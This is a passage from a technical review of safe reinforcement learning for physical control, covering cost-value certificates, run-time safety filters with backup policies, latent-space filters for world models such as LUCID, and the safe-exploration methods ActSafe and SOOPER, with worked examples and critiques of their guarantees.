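The pessimistic cost-value $1.82|x|+1.64$ is below 3.47 only if $|x|<1.01$. Barely half of the safe set passes.

| Dynamics used for the value | Lowest value | Threshold | Certified states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, $0.55x$ | 0 | 2 | $\lvert x\rvert<1.01$ |
| Worst case, band $0.1\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 | 2 | $\lvert x\rvert<0.92$ |
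| Worst case, band 0.1 | 1.64 | 3.47 | $\lvert x\rvert<1.01$ |
| Worst case, band 0.1, lowest value taken as 0 | 0 | 2 | $\lvert x\rvert<0.20$ |

Knowing the true dynamics exactly gives the same limit of 1.01, so model uncertainty is not the cause. The two figures match only by coincidence. The last row shows the result when the engineer knows only that costs cannot be negative, and so uses zero in place of the lowest value.

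The loss comes from adding up costs over time. Under the true dynamics, a start at $x=1.5$ costs 1.5 immediately and 2.97 in total. The lemma must hold even if some unsafe state costs 2 immediately and nothing afterwards, so it cannot certify a state whose total is 2 or more. No such unsafe state exists in this system, where a start at $x=2$ costs 3.96 in total. One could instead search all the unsafe states for the lowest pessimistic cost-value and use that as the threshold. Here it is 5.27, which would certify every safe state.

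In other systems, no threshold on the discounted cost separates safe behavior from unsafe behavior. For example, suppose a car has a speed limit of 2 and its cost at each step is its speed. Cruising at 1.9 forever is safe and has a discounted cost of 19 at $\gamma=0.9$, while driving at 2.1 for one step and then stopping is unsafe and has a cost of only 2.1. Any threshold that excludes the brief violation also excludes the safe cruise.

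The lemma is more conservative for slow systems, because their costs take longer to decay. If the true dynamics were $x'=0.95x$ and the discount factor 0.99, the state would still never leave the safe set, but the lemma would certify only states with $|x|<0.12$.

Besides the threshold, the certificate needs a drift condition. With the constant band, the original condition fails near zero, so Proposition 4.1 does not apply. The repaired condition holds with $\rho=0.5$ and $q=0.099$. Starting from $x=0.5$, it guarantees only that the probability of a violation within 10 steps is at most 82 per cent, although the true probability is zero. A better argument uses the fact that this system has no noise. The worst-case value after each step is half the current value plus 1, so a value that starts below 3.47 always stays below it.

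With the 0-or-1 cost, the pessimistic cost-value is zero throughout the safe set, because no plausible model reaches an unsafe state from $|x|<2$. The direct bound on the probability of a violation is therefore zero too, which correctly certifies the whole safe set. Some of the run-time filters described next use the worst moment of each run instead of its total. That also certifies the whole safe set here, and the cost can still rise gradually towards the boundary.

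## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

A safety certificate covers one policy, and the policies that are easiest to certify, such as keeping a car parked, often accomplish little. A *safety filter* lets another policy drive the car and checks each action just before the car carries it out. If an action fails the check, the filter changes it or hands control to a *backup policy*, a cautious one certified in advance.

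### Building a filter from the pessimistic cost-value

Curi and colleagues first train the backup policy, ignoring the reward. They use the game described earlier, taking gradient steps that adjust $\pi$ to lower the worst-case cost, averaged over starting states, and the hallucinated disturbance $\eta$ to raise it. Training takes place entirely in simulation and also produces an estimate of $V_{\text{safe}}(x)$, the backup policy's pessimistic cost-value from each state.

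At run time, the main policy proposes an action. The filter then picks the nearest action $u$ that satisfies

$$\max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^d}\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{safe}}\big(\mu(x,u)+\beta\,\Sigma(x,u)\,\eta+\omega\big)\big]\le\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ lies below the threshold $\bar\xi$ from the previous section. In words, the backup policy could still take over after this action at a tolerable worst-case cost. The main policy does not appear in $V_{\text{safe}}$, so it can be anything, including a neural network that is still learning.

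Noise may push the system into a state where $V_{\text{safe}}(x)$ already exceeds $\xi$. The backup policy then takes control until the value is back at or below $\xi$.

The earlier example with the constant band can illustrate the filter once the control is separated from the dynamics. The model becomes $x'=x+u$, and the backup policy $u=-0.5x$ gives the same $x'=0.5x$ as before. Unsafe states start at $|x|=2$, the backup's pessimistic cost-value is $1.82|x|+1.64$, and $\bar\xi$ is 3.47. With $\xi=3.3$, the worst-case next state must stay within 0.915 of zero.

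Suppose the system is at 0.5 and the main policy proposes $u=0.8$. The model predicts 1.3, the adversary can make it 1.4, and the value there is 4.18. The filter therefore reduces $u$ to 0.315. A proposal of 0.2 would pass unchanged.

### Why one step of search is enough

Many earlier filters search over a sequence of future actions to make sure a safe recovery exists. This filter searches over only one action and one disturbance, because $V_{\text{safe}}(x')$ already accounts for the worst case from $x'$ onward. The robust Bellman equation can separate the current step from later ones because the adversary's choice at one step does not restrict its later choices.

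For HalfCheetah, one step involves choosing 23 numbers, and searching over 20 steps at once would involve 460.

By Theorem 4.1 of the paper, the filtered policy is K-step $\delta$-safe from every state with $V_{\text{safe}}(x)\le\xi$ if the model is well-calibrated and the backup policy meets the drift condition against the hallucinated disturbance. The drift condition guarantees that the filter always has at least one action to choose from. The value falls on average under the backup policy, so the backup action passes the check whenever the current value is at most $\xi$.

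The filtered policy can be much riskier than the backup policy alone. Let $C_{\min}=0$, $\bar\xi=1$ and $\xi=0.1$. By the argument in the previous section, the backup policy alone would leave the safe set with probability at most 10 per cent, however long the run. The filter only requires the expected next value to be at most 0.1, and it applies this limit afresh at each step. It would therefore let the main policy keep choosing actions that lead to a value of 0 with probability 90 per cent and 1 with probability 10 per cent. After 10 such steps, the value has reached 1 with probability 65 per cent. So $\delta$ has to grow with $K$, and a designer who wants long runs needs a smaller $\xi$.

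Most real noise violates the drift condition, as the previous section showed. But the numerical example above has no noise, so the limit holds at every step without averaging, and the filtered system never leaves the safe set.

### Pitch control and HalfCheetah

Curi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks, each for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. In one, an aircraft's pitch angle starts at $-0.2$ radians and must not rise above 0. In the other, HalfCheetah must keep a running average of its speed below 2. The model, an ensemble of five networks, learned from ten episodes of random actions, which happened to be safe from the given starting states, and then from every later episode. The filter found each action by sampling 1,000 candidates and refining them over five rounds.

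The three competitors were soft actor-critic with no constraint, a version of it that penalises violations, and Safe-CEM, which plans with a learned model.

| Task | Methods without any violation | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch control | Safety filter | Comparable for all methods |
| HalfCheetah | Safety filter, Safe-CEM | Both slightly below the other two; filter above Safe-CEM |

Curi and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the backup policy. HalfCheetah stops if it does nothing, so almost any backup works. The aircraft needs active control to stay within its limit, so the learned backup was crucial there.

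The theorem does not explain these results. In both tasks the cost at the edge of the safe set is 0, so the theorem's threshold is $\bar\xi=0.99\,C_{\min}$, where $C_{\min}$ is negative. Only states within 1 per cent of the lowest possible value qualify, which would leave the main policy almost no freedom. Curi and colleagues instead tune $\xi$. The ensemble's error band and the trained adversary have no guarantee either.

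Even as experimental evidence, 90 episodes without a violation after the random phase are compatible with a risk as high as 3.3 per cent per episode, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming that the episodes are independent and equally risky. The pitch task also shows that a backup policy minimises its cost exactly as written. The cost here is the angle itself, so the policy achieves the lowest total by pushing the angle as far below zero as possible. This satisfies the constraint but would be undesirable in a real aircraft.

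### Recording the worst moment of a run

In the example, the filter blocked a move to 1.3 even though under every plausible model the system would have stayed at or below 1.4, well short of 2. The sum of costs was high because the system would have spent several steps away from zero. Using only the cost at the worst moment of a run, instead of the sum, avoids this problem.

Let the *margin* $\ell(x)$ be positive in safe states and negative in failed ones, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the car's radius. The value $V(x)$ is now the lowest margin over the entire run when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. Higher values are safer, so the signs are the reverse of those for costs. The value satisfies

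$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest later margin. Control theorists call this approach *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability*. If $V(x)$ is negative, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

In the example, $\ell(x)=2-|x|$, and the value is positive at every state in the safe set. A filter that requires a positive worst-case next value would let through, unchanged, the push of 0.8 and any other action whose predicted next state is within 1.9 of zero.

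The disturbance moves second in this recursion, which gives it the advantage of reacting to the controller's choice, as *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes. Suppose a car is driving near an obstacle and a fault can reverse its steering at any moment. If the driver knew about each reversal beforehand, they could cancel it by turning the wheel the other way. When the reversal comes after the driver's choice, any turn can become a turn towards the obstacle, so driving straight is often the safest option.

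A learned error band fits this framework, with the hallucinated disturbance as $d$. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) used a Gaussian process to estimate the range of the disturbance. This range contains the true disturbance at any single state with a chosen probability, which is a weaker guarantee than containing it at all states at once with the same probability.

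### What the discount factor does to the worst moment

Repeatedly applying this recursion need not converge to the right answer. If a car can stay parked forever, the equation for the parked state is $V=\min\{\ell,V\}$, and every number up to $\ell$ solves it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a discount factor introduced in 2019. In the form that later filters use, the update is

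$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

This has a unique solution, but the sign of $V$ no longer separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that some discounted versions gain convergence by changing what the value means, and they propose one that keeps the original meaning.

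Suppose the margin is 1 in safe states and $-1$ in failed ones. A state from which failure is certain in exactly $k$ steps then has a discounted value of $1-2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.95$ this turns positive at $k=14$, so the filter would classify the state as safe if the unavoidable failure is 14 or more steps away. At $\gamma=0.9999$ that happens only at around 6,900 steps. A low discount factor does no harm if every failure can still be averted a few steps ahead, but for a heavy vehicle on ice, failure may become unavoidable much earlier.

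### Filters for models learned from images

So far the state has been a short list of known quantities. But a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets has only camera images, and nobody can write down a formula for spilling. Robots in such tasks use a *world model*. Its *encoder* compresses each image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, and a network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

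Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built the first *latent safety filter* on such a model. They trained a classifier to recognise failures in latent states, used its output as the margin, and solved the worst-moment recursion by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The filter cut the failures of an imitation-trained policy by 63.6 per cent. It also let a person move the bag freely by remote control, and corrected motions that would have spilled the contents.

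That recursion has no adversary and averages over the model's predictions, so an action can pass even when failure is likely. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 60 per cent and $-1$ with probability 40 per cent, the average is 0.2, and the action passes. Nakamura and colleagues also note that any assurance holds only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier.

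A world model can make implausible predictions outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When an imagined run entered that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The paper's filter counts a transition as a failure if an ensemble's predictions for it differ by more than a calibrated amount. This applies MOReL's hard cut-off to the worst moment instead of the total reward.

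The models in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction, though. *When World Models Lie* describes a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and the existing filters did not prevent a collision. The proposed filter measures prediction errors by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It then uses the lowest safety value within the self-adjusting error band described earlier. The errors rose as the car entered the slippery zone, so the filter steered the car away in time.

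### Which latent transitions are plausible

A ball in latent space is a crude way to represent the possible outcomes of an action. The encoder places images wherever it helps prediction, so latent states that are close together may represent situations that cannot follow from the same action, and equally possible outcomes may lie far apart. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) define the set differently in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, using a method they call LUCID.

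Their motivating task is a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without flipping it. The cameras cannot see how oily the spatula is, and the same motion may succeed or fail depending on the oil. To the world model, this hidden cause looks like noise, so it shows up as a spread in the predicted distribution $f_z(\cdot\mid z,a)$ of the next latent state. LUCID's adversary replaces that distribution with another one, $f^d_z$, subject to two limits:

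$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f^d_z\,\|\,f_z\big)\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathbb{P}_{z'\sim f^d_z}\big(s(z')>\epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)\le\alpha .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. World models of this kind are already trained to reduce a KL divergence between the encoder's distribution given the next image and the distribution predicted without it, so the same measure reflects what the model has learned about the dynamics.

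If the prediction gives two outcomes equal probability, forcing one of them requires a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Forcing an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent requires 4.6. For a normal distribution, shifting the mean by $s_j$ in each latent dimension without changing the spread $\sigma_j$ requires $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j^2/\sigma_j^2$. With $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}=2$, the adversary can shift the mean by $2\sigma$ in one dimension, or by $0.35\sigma$ in each of 32 dimensions.

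The plausible-model set used so far let the adversary push every dimension to its limit at once. The meaning of $\sigma$ has also changed, and it now includes everything that appears random under the model, rather than epistemic uncertainty only. This suits the egg, because the oil stays the same throughout a run and its effects do not average out.

The second limit applies to predictions unlike anything in the training data. A separate network gives each latent state a score $s(z')$, which is high for unfamiliar states, and the adversary may put at most a share $\alpha$ of its probability on states that score above $\epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}$. Without this limit, the adversary could steer towards hallucinated failures.

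### Calibrating on whole runs and training the adversary

Seo and Bajcsy set both thresholds by conformal prediction. For each threshold, they record the highest score in each held-out run and use a high quantile of these maxima. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a new run from the same source stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 99 per cent. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the share of steps above the threshold.

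The robust recursion for a latent state $z$ is

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\min_{f^d_z}\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim f^d_z}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Three networks learn to solve its discounted form by playing against each other inside the world model. One estimates the value, another is the backup policy, and the third is the adversary, which outputs changes to the mean and spread of each prediction. These changes start at zero, and the adversary learns faster than the backup policy so that the policy always trains against a strong adversary.

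The two limits on the adversary enter as penalties, each of which is zero while the adversary stays within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. At run time, the filter passes the proposed action if that action's estimated worst-case value is positive. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. Unlike the filter of Curi and colleagues, this filter does not search for a nearby action.

### Tests with a known answer

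Seo and Bajcsy checked LUCID against an exact solution in a simulation of a car that drives at 1 metre per second around a circular obstacle and controls only its turning rate. The world model received only images. The steering randomly reversed in one version of the task, and in the other the car drifted sideways or lengthwise at up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction. They then filtered 1,000 recorded action sequences, half of which would have failed in the worst case.

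In the table, a false alarm is a safe state that the filter classifies as unsafe, and a miss is an unsafe state that it classifies as safe. "Worst of 10 samples" draws ten next states from the world model and uses the least safe one. Seo and Bajcsy report failures only for the complete methods.

| Method | Reversals: false alarms | Misses | Failures | Drift: false alarms | Misses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
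| Average prediction | 0.6% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| Worst of 10 samples | 5.7% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| LUCID, no in-distribution limit | 38.1% | 0.1% | | 75.9% | 0.0% | |
| LUCID, half the radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | | 0.1% | 27.1% | |
| LUCID, double the radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | | 73.3% | 0.7% | |
| LUCID, ordinary distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | | 0.1% | 25.0% | |

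Ordinary distance failed in opposite directions on the two tasks, which supports the claim that it means little in latent space. The in-distribution limit matters just as much, because without it the filter misclassified three quarters of the safe states in the drift task as unsafe.

The results also depend heavily on the radius $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling it lets the adversary shift the mean only 41 per cent further, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift, but it raised false alarms in the drift task from 2.3 to 73.3 per cent. The calibrated radius worked well here, but a modest calibration error could make such a filter useless.

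### Pouring blocks and serving eggs

The next task had no exact solution to compare with. A simulated robot arm had to tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. The mass, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied at random, and the robot could not observe them. Seo and Bajcsy filtered two policies for 2,000 runs each, one trained on rewards and the other trained to imitate successful runs.

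| Filter | Reward-trained: success | Failure | Imitation-trained: success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| LUCID, no in-distribution limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

Reducing failures did not always increase the number of finished tasks. The researchers also replayed each of 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 different physical settings. LUCID cut failures from 47 to 11 per cent, but successes rose only from 33 to 34 per cent. With LUCID, the arm neither failed nor finished in more than half of the replays. That may be acceptable when a failure would break an egg or spill a glass of water.

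This filter used a discount factor of 0.95, so by the calculation above, its value could be positive for a state 14 steps before an unavoidable failure. For the car and the real robot, the discount factor rose to 0.9999 during training.

Seo and Bajcsy had a real robot arm serve an egg with a spatula. They used three spatula surfaces, one bare and two covered with different tapes, to imitate different amounts of oil. On each surface, they replayed 20 successful and 30 failed recordings. Robust filtering reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

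The learned adversary can also help choose among several proposed actions. A large pretrained robot policy suggested eight short action sequences at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the best outcome under the adversary. Success rose from 35 per cent (7 of 20 trials) to 70 per cent (14 of 20). Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much, in either direction, in about one of every 18 such comparisons.

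Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use calibrated latent errors in the planner itself, without a separate filter. The planner looks for action sequences whose possible latent outcomes all meet the constraints, and it was safer than the planners they compared it with.

### Which of LUCID's guarantees survive training

The calibration guarantee doesn't depend on the adversary, so it holds even when training is imperfect, but the number of held-out runs limits how much coverage one can claim. The egg task had 50 held-out runs, which support a claim of at most 98 per cent coverage on average over possible calibration sets. For the set actually collected, one can claim at most 94 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence.

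As explained earlier, such a guarantee breaks when the policy changes, and a filter changes the policy by overriding the robot's actions. Seo and Bajcsy also warn that the coverage may weaken as the adversary steers imagined runs away from the calibration data.

The second guarantee is that if the true latent dynamics lie in the set, the exact robust value of a policy is never higher than its value under the true dynamics. The proof uses the same reasoning as the one for the pessimistic cost-value, and assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict the future.

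Replacing the hard limits with penalties hardly weakens this result. Distributions that respect both limits completely incur no penalty, so an adversary that solved the penalised problem exactly would do at least as much harm as the worst of them. The one exception is a distribution that uses the allowance $\alpha$ for unfamiliar states, which incurs a small penalty even though the set permits it. Otherwise, the penalties make the value more cautious.

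The trained networks are a bigger problem, because a trained adversary may miss the worst case, which makes the estimated value too high, and the value network may be wrong where it has seen few examples. Seo and Bajcsy state that the exact guarantees hold only to the extent that training solves the game. The trained filter therefore has no proven lower bound on safety.

An exact solution would not limit the probability of failure either. The recursion still averages over next states under the distribution the adversary chooses, so the value can be positive even when the risk of failure is substantial, as in the 60-to-40 example.

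### What the encoder leaves out

An adversary in latent space cannot represent a danger that the encoder discards. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a two-variable system. Safety requires $1-x_1-x_2$ to stay above zero, but the encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, which grows exponentially unless it starts at zero.

If $x_1$ stays at zero and $x_2$ grows by about 10 per cent per second, the system remains safe forever when $x_2$ starts at exactly 0 but fails after 46 seconds when $x_2$ starts at 0.01. The latent state and the actions are identical in both cases, and the world model predicts the latent state perfectly. A monitor that receives only these signals cannot distinguish the two cases, so collecting more calibration data in latent space would not help.

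Mootz and colleagues also show when a latent certificate carries over to the physical system. The hidden part's effect on safety must stay bounded, for instance because the hidden part dies away by itself. The certificate then needs two extra margins, one for the error in the latent dynamics and one for how much safety can vary among physical states that share a latent state. In their cart-pole experiments, the second margin indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error did not.

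Calibration can hide such a gap. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a ball through a maze containing a randomly placed block, visible only through the camera. They calibrated three filters to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. The filters differed in where the safety labels entered the training.

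| Where the labels enter | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with the labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The unchanged world model had learned to ignore the block. Its filter met the 2 per cent target overall because most hazards involved the walls, but it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. To meet the target, it also had to reject many safe actions that looked the same as dangerous ones in latent space.

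The separate encoder kept the block in view, and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Collisions ended 7 per cent of its episodes, compared with 48 per cent without a filter. The calibration used random actions, so its 2 per cent guarantee does not yet extend to the actions a planner proposes.

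## Learning on the real system without breaking the constraint

A safety filter can guard a policy during learning, but it does not choose which data to collect. An agent learning on the real system must make that choice while satisfying the constraint in every episode, including the first, so it may run only policies that are safe under the worst plausible model. The best policy may not be among them at first. To certify it, the agent must use already certified policies to collect data that narrow the error band in the states the best policy would visit. Researchers call the gradual growth of the certified set *safe-set expansion*.

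For the braking car, expansion happens without a detour, because braking hard is safe and also reveals the friction. Other tasks need a deliberate detour to gather information. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by a long road, for a return of 5, or over a bridge that might be slippery, for a return of 10. Crossing the bridge is actually within the safety budget but exceeds it under the worst plausible model. The robot could safely drive onto the first metre of the bridge, measure the grip and turn back, for a return of 3.

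An agent that maximises reward takes the long road forever. Optimism doesn't help, because even the best plausible outcome of turning back is worth less than the long road. The agent needs some incentive to visit places just because their dynamics are uncertain.

### ActSafe: expand first, then earn the reward

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, provides this incentive by splitting learning into two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task reward and runs whichever certified policy would pass through the most uncertainty. It then maximises the reward over the set of certified policies, which exploration has enlarged.

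Episodes last $T$ steps, without a discount. Write $P_n(\pi)$ for the pessimistic cost-value of a policy over the intersection of all the error bands so far. The agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe. After each episode it adds every policy $\pi$ that is close enough to some policy $\pi'$ already in the set:

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le \xi .$$

The distance $D$ limits how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. If $\Delta u_t$ is the difference between the actions the two policies would take in state $x_t$, then

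$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c\|\Delta u_t\|,\,2c_{\max}\} + T c_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\|\Delta u_t\|}{\sigma_w},\,1\Big\}\Big],$$

where the average is over the states that $\pi'$ visits on the real system. The constants $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how sharply the cost and the dynamics respond to a change of action. The term with $L_c$ covers the immediate cost of acting differently. The other term covers the later consequences, using the same overlap of noise that justified the uncertainty penalty.

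A policy that passes this test is safe, because its true cost is at most $P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')$. But the test is extremely strict. With $T=100$, $c_{\max}=L_c=L_f=1$ and noise of 0.1, if the actions differ by 0.001 at every step, $D$ is about 100, the cost of the worst possible episode. With 10 units of budget to spare, the actions may differ by only about 0.0001. The agent also cannot evaluate $D$ exactly, because $D$ averages over states that come from the unknown dynamics.

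During the expansion stage the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma(x_t,\pi(x_t))\|\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the certified set. It chooses both a policy and the plausible dynamics under which that policy would meet the most uncertainty. Running the policy reduces $\sigma$ along its path. The pessimistic costs of certified policies then fall, which leaves more of the budget for differences between policies, so the set can grow again.

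### How many episodes the theorem asks for

Suppose the dynamics have a known norm bound, the noise is normally distributed and the starting policies are safe. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. The theorem also says when the agent may stop expanding. After $n^\star$ episodes, its policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that $H$ rounds of expansion could reach. This $n^\star$ is the smallest whole number for which

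$$\frac{n^\star}{\gamma_{n^\star}\,\beta_{n^\star}^4} \ \ge\ \frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4}{\epsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d\,\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_w^2)} .$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the information gain, $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty before any data, and $C$ is $(1+\sqrt d)$ times the largest of $c_{\max}$, $\sigma_0$ and the highest reward per step. According to As and colleagues, this is the first result to combine safety with a finite number of episodes for model-based learning with continuous states and actions.

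The number is far too large to be practical. For one state dimension, ten steps, one round of expansion, noise of 0.1, all other scales equal to 1 and a tolerance of 1 out of a possible return of 10, the right-hand side is about 6.9 million. The proof in the appendix also divides $C$ by the noise level, which raises this to 69 billion. Both figures must still be multiplied by $\gamma_n\beta_n^4$, and doubling the horizon multiplies them by 64.

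The comparison is only with the best policy that expansion could reach, which may not be the best policy overall. If every chain of small changes from the starting policies to the best policy passes through an unsafe one, the agent never gets there. For example, a robot that can either creep through a doorway or jump over the wall may be unable to learn to jump, because a partial jump would hit the wall.

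### What ActSafe runs in practice

Nobody can list the certified set for a neural-network policy, so the practical version drops the admission rule and searches directly for a policy whose worst-case cost under the latest error band is within the budget. This is safe because the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost, so the true cost is within the budget too. As and colleagues instead justify the change by saying that all such policies belong to the theoretical safe set. That need not be true, because the admission rule admits only policies close to certified ones.

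The worst case is also approximate. In the experiments with Gaussian processes, the planner simulates several runs, draws each next state at random from the model's prediction, and takes the highest cost among the runs. Random errors partly cancel, so this can miss the worst case in the same way as the untrained adversary beside the barrier. The version for camera images uses an ensemble of world models and a tuned uncertainty penalty. It enforces the budget with a logarithmic barrier, a term in the objective that grows without limit as the estimated cost approaches the budget.

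The agent modeled the dynamics with Gaussian processes, explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each, then used the resulting model to plan a swing-up. The pendulum had to keep its angular speed below 6, and the cart had to stay near the middle of its track. ActSafe broke neither constraint while exploring. A version that used only the model's average prediction and OPAX, an exploration method without constraints, both broke them. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

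The image experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. The cost budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy could incur some cost in every episode and still count as safe. Instead of starting from a safe policy, ActSafe had 200,000 warm-up steps, 4 per cent of the total, in which violations did not count. Afterwards it violated the constraint much less than the competing methods, though an earlier method called LAMBDA earned slightly more reward. In three tasks that gave hardly any reward until the robot came close to its target, ActSafe did much better than an agent that only sought reward, and exceeded the budget once.

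Constraints can make exploration easier. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned to swing up the pole after a million exploratory steps. OPAX, which explored without the constraint, failed after a million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller region that ActSafe has to explore.

The 200,000 unprotected warm-up steps may include many crashes, which is a serious drawback on a real robot. The warm-up can be done in a simulator instead. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then moved to another with different motor gearing and floor damping. The transfer was not always safe without pessimism and the barrier method.

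### SOOPER: spend the budget, then hand over

In the two-stage design, the agent may perform very badly at the task throughout the expansion stage. Wendl and colleagues avoid this separate stage in SOOPER, which lets a learning policy act until a backup policy must take over.

At step $t$, the agent adds up the discounted cost it has actually incurred in this episode. It then adds the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action $u_t$ and following the backup policy from then on. The learning policy acts as long as

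$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c(x_k,u_k) + \gamma^t Q(x_t,u_t) < \xi .$$

Here $Q$ is a penalised cost, which is a valid upper bound if its uncertainty multiplier is large enough. When the sum reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Wendl and colleagues state this in their proof, although the formula in their theorem re-evaluates the condition at each step.

The one-dimensional example from the safety filter illustrates the rule. The model is $x'=x+u$ with an error band of 0.1, the cost is $|x|$, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the backup policy halves the state at each step. Suppose the learning policy earns its reward by holding the system at $x=1$, the real system matches the model, and the budget is 5.5. Holding the state costs 1 now, and the pessimistic cost of handing over to the backup policy afterward is 3.27, so $Q=4.27$.

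| Step | Cost so far | Discounted $Q$ | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.27 | 4.27 | Learning policy |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.85 | 4.85 | Learning policy |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.46 | 5.36 | Learning policy |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.11 | 5.82 | Backup policy from now on |

The episode costs 4.04, leaving 1.46 of the budget unused. If enough data had shrunk the error band to zero, the learning policy could have held the state for five steps instead of three, at a total cost of 5.17. The agent therefore gets more freedom as it learns, without needing a list of certified policies.

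Curi and colleagues' filter compares the future cost with the same limit at every step, regardless of the cost already incurred. SOOPER tracks the accumulated cost, so the learning policy can enter states that the backup policy would avoid, but not indefinitely.

### A gap in the safety proof

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this rule keeps the expected discounted cost within the budget in every episode. The conclusion holds for systems without noise, such as the one in the table. With noise it can fail, because the account includes only harm that occurred and leaves out risks that did not lead to harm.

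Consider a car whose dynamics are fully known. On the road, the backup policy incurs no cost. If the car is off the road, returning costs 2. The learning policy chooses a manoeuvre that puts the car off the road half the time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 1, the sum before the manoeuvre is $0.99\times0.5\times2=0.99$, so the rule allows it. If the car stays on the road, it has incurred no cost, so the rule allows another attempt. Allowing up to two attempts gives an expected cost of 1.48, and allowing unlimited attempts gives 1.96, almost twice the budget.

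The proof wrongly treats the handover time as fixed in advance. It depends on chance, because the backup policy takes over after a bad outcome, but the learning policy can take the risk again after a good one. One remedy would be to count against the budget the expected cost that each action adds compared with the backup policy, whether or not the harm occurs, plus an allowance for model error. The first attempt would then use 0.99 of the budget, and the second would be refused.

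The size of this problem depends on how much a single step of noise can change the future cost. The effect is small for a heavy vehicle that drifts by a few millimetres and large near the edge of a cliff. ActSafe avoids the problem because it certifies a complete policy before the episode begins.

### Planning in a model whose episodes end at the handover

SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, trains the learning policy in simulation, where unsafe behavior does no harm. When the rule would hand control to the backup policy, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to the backup policy's worst-case return from that state.

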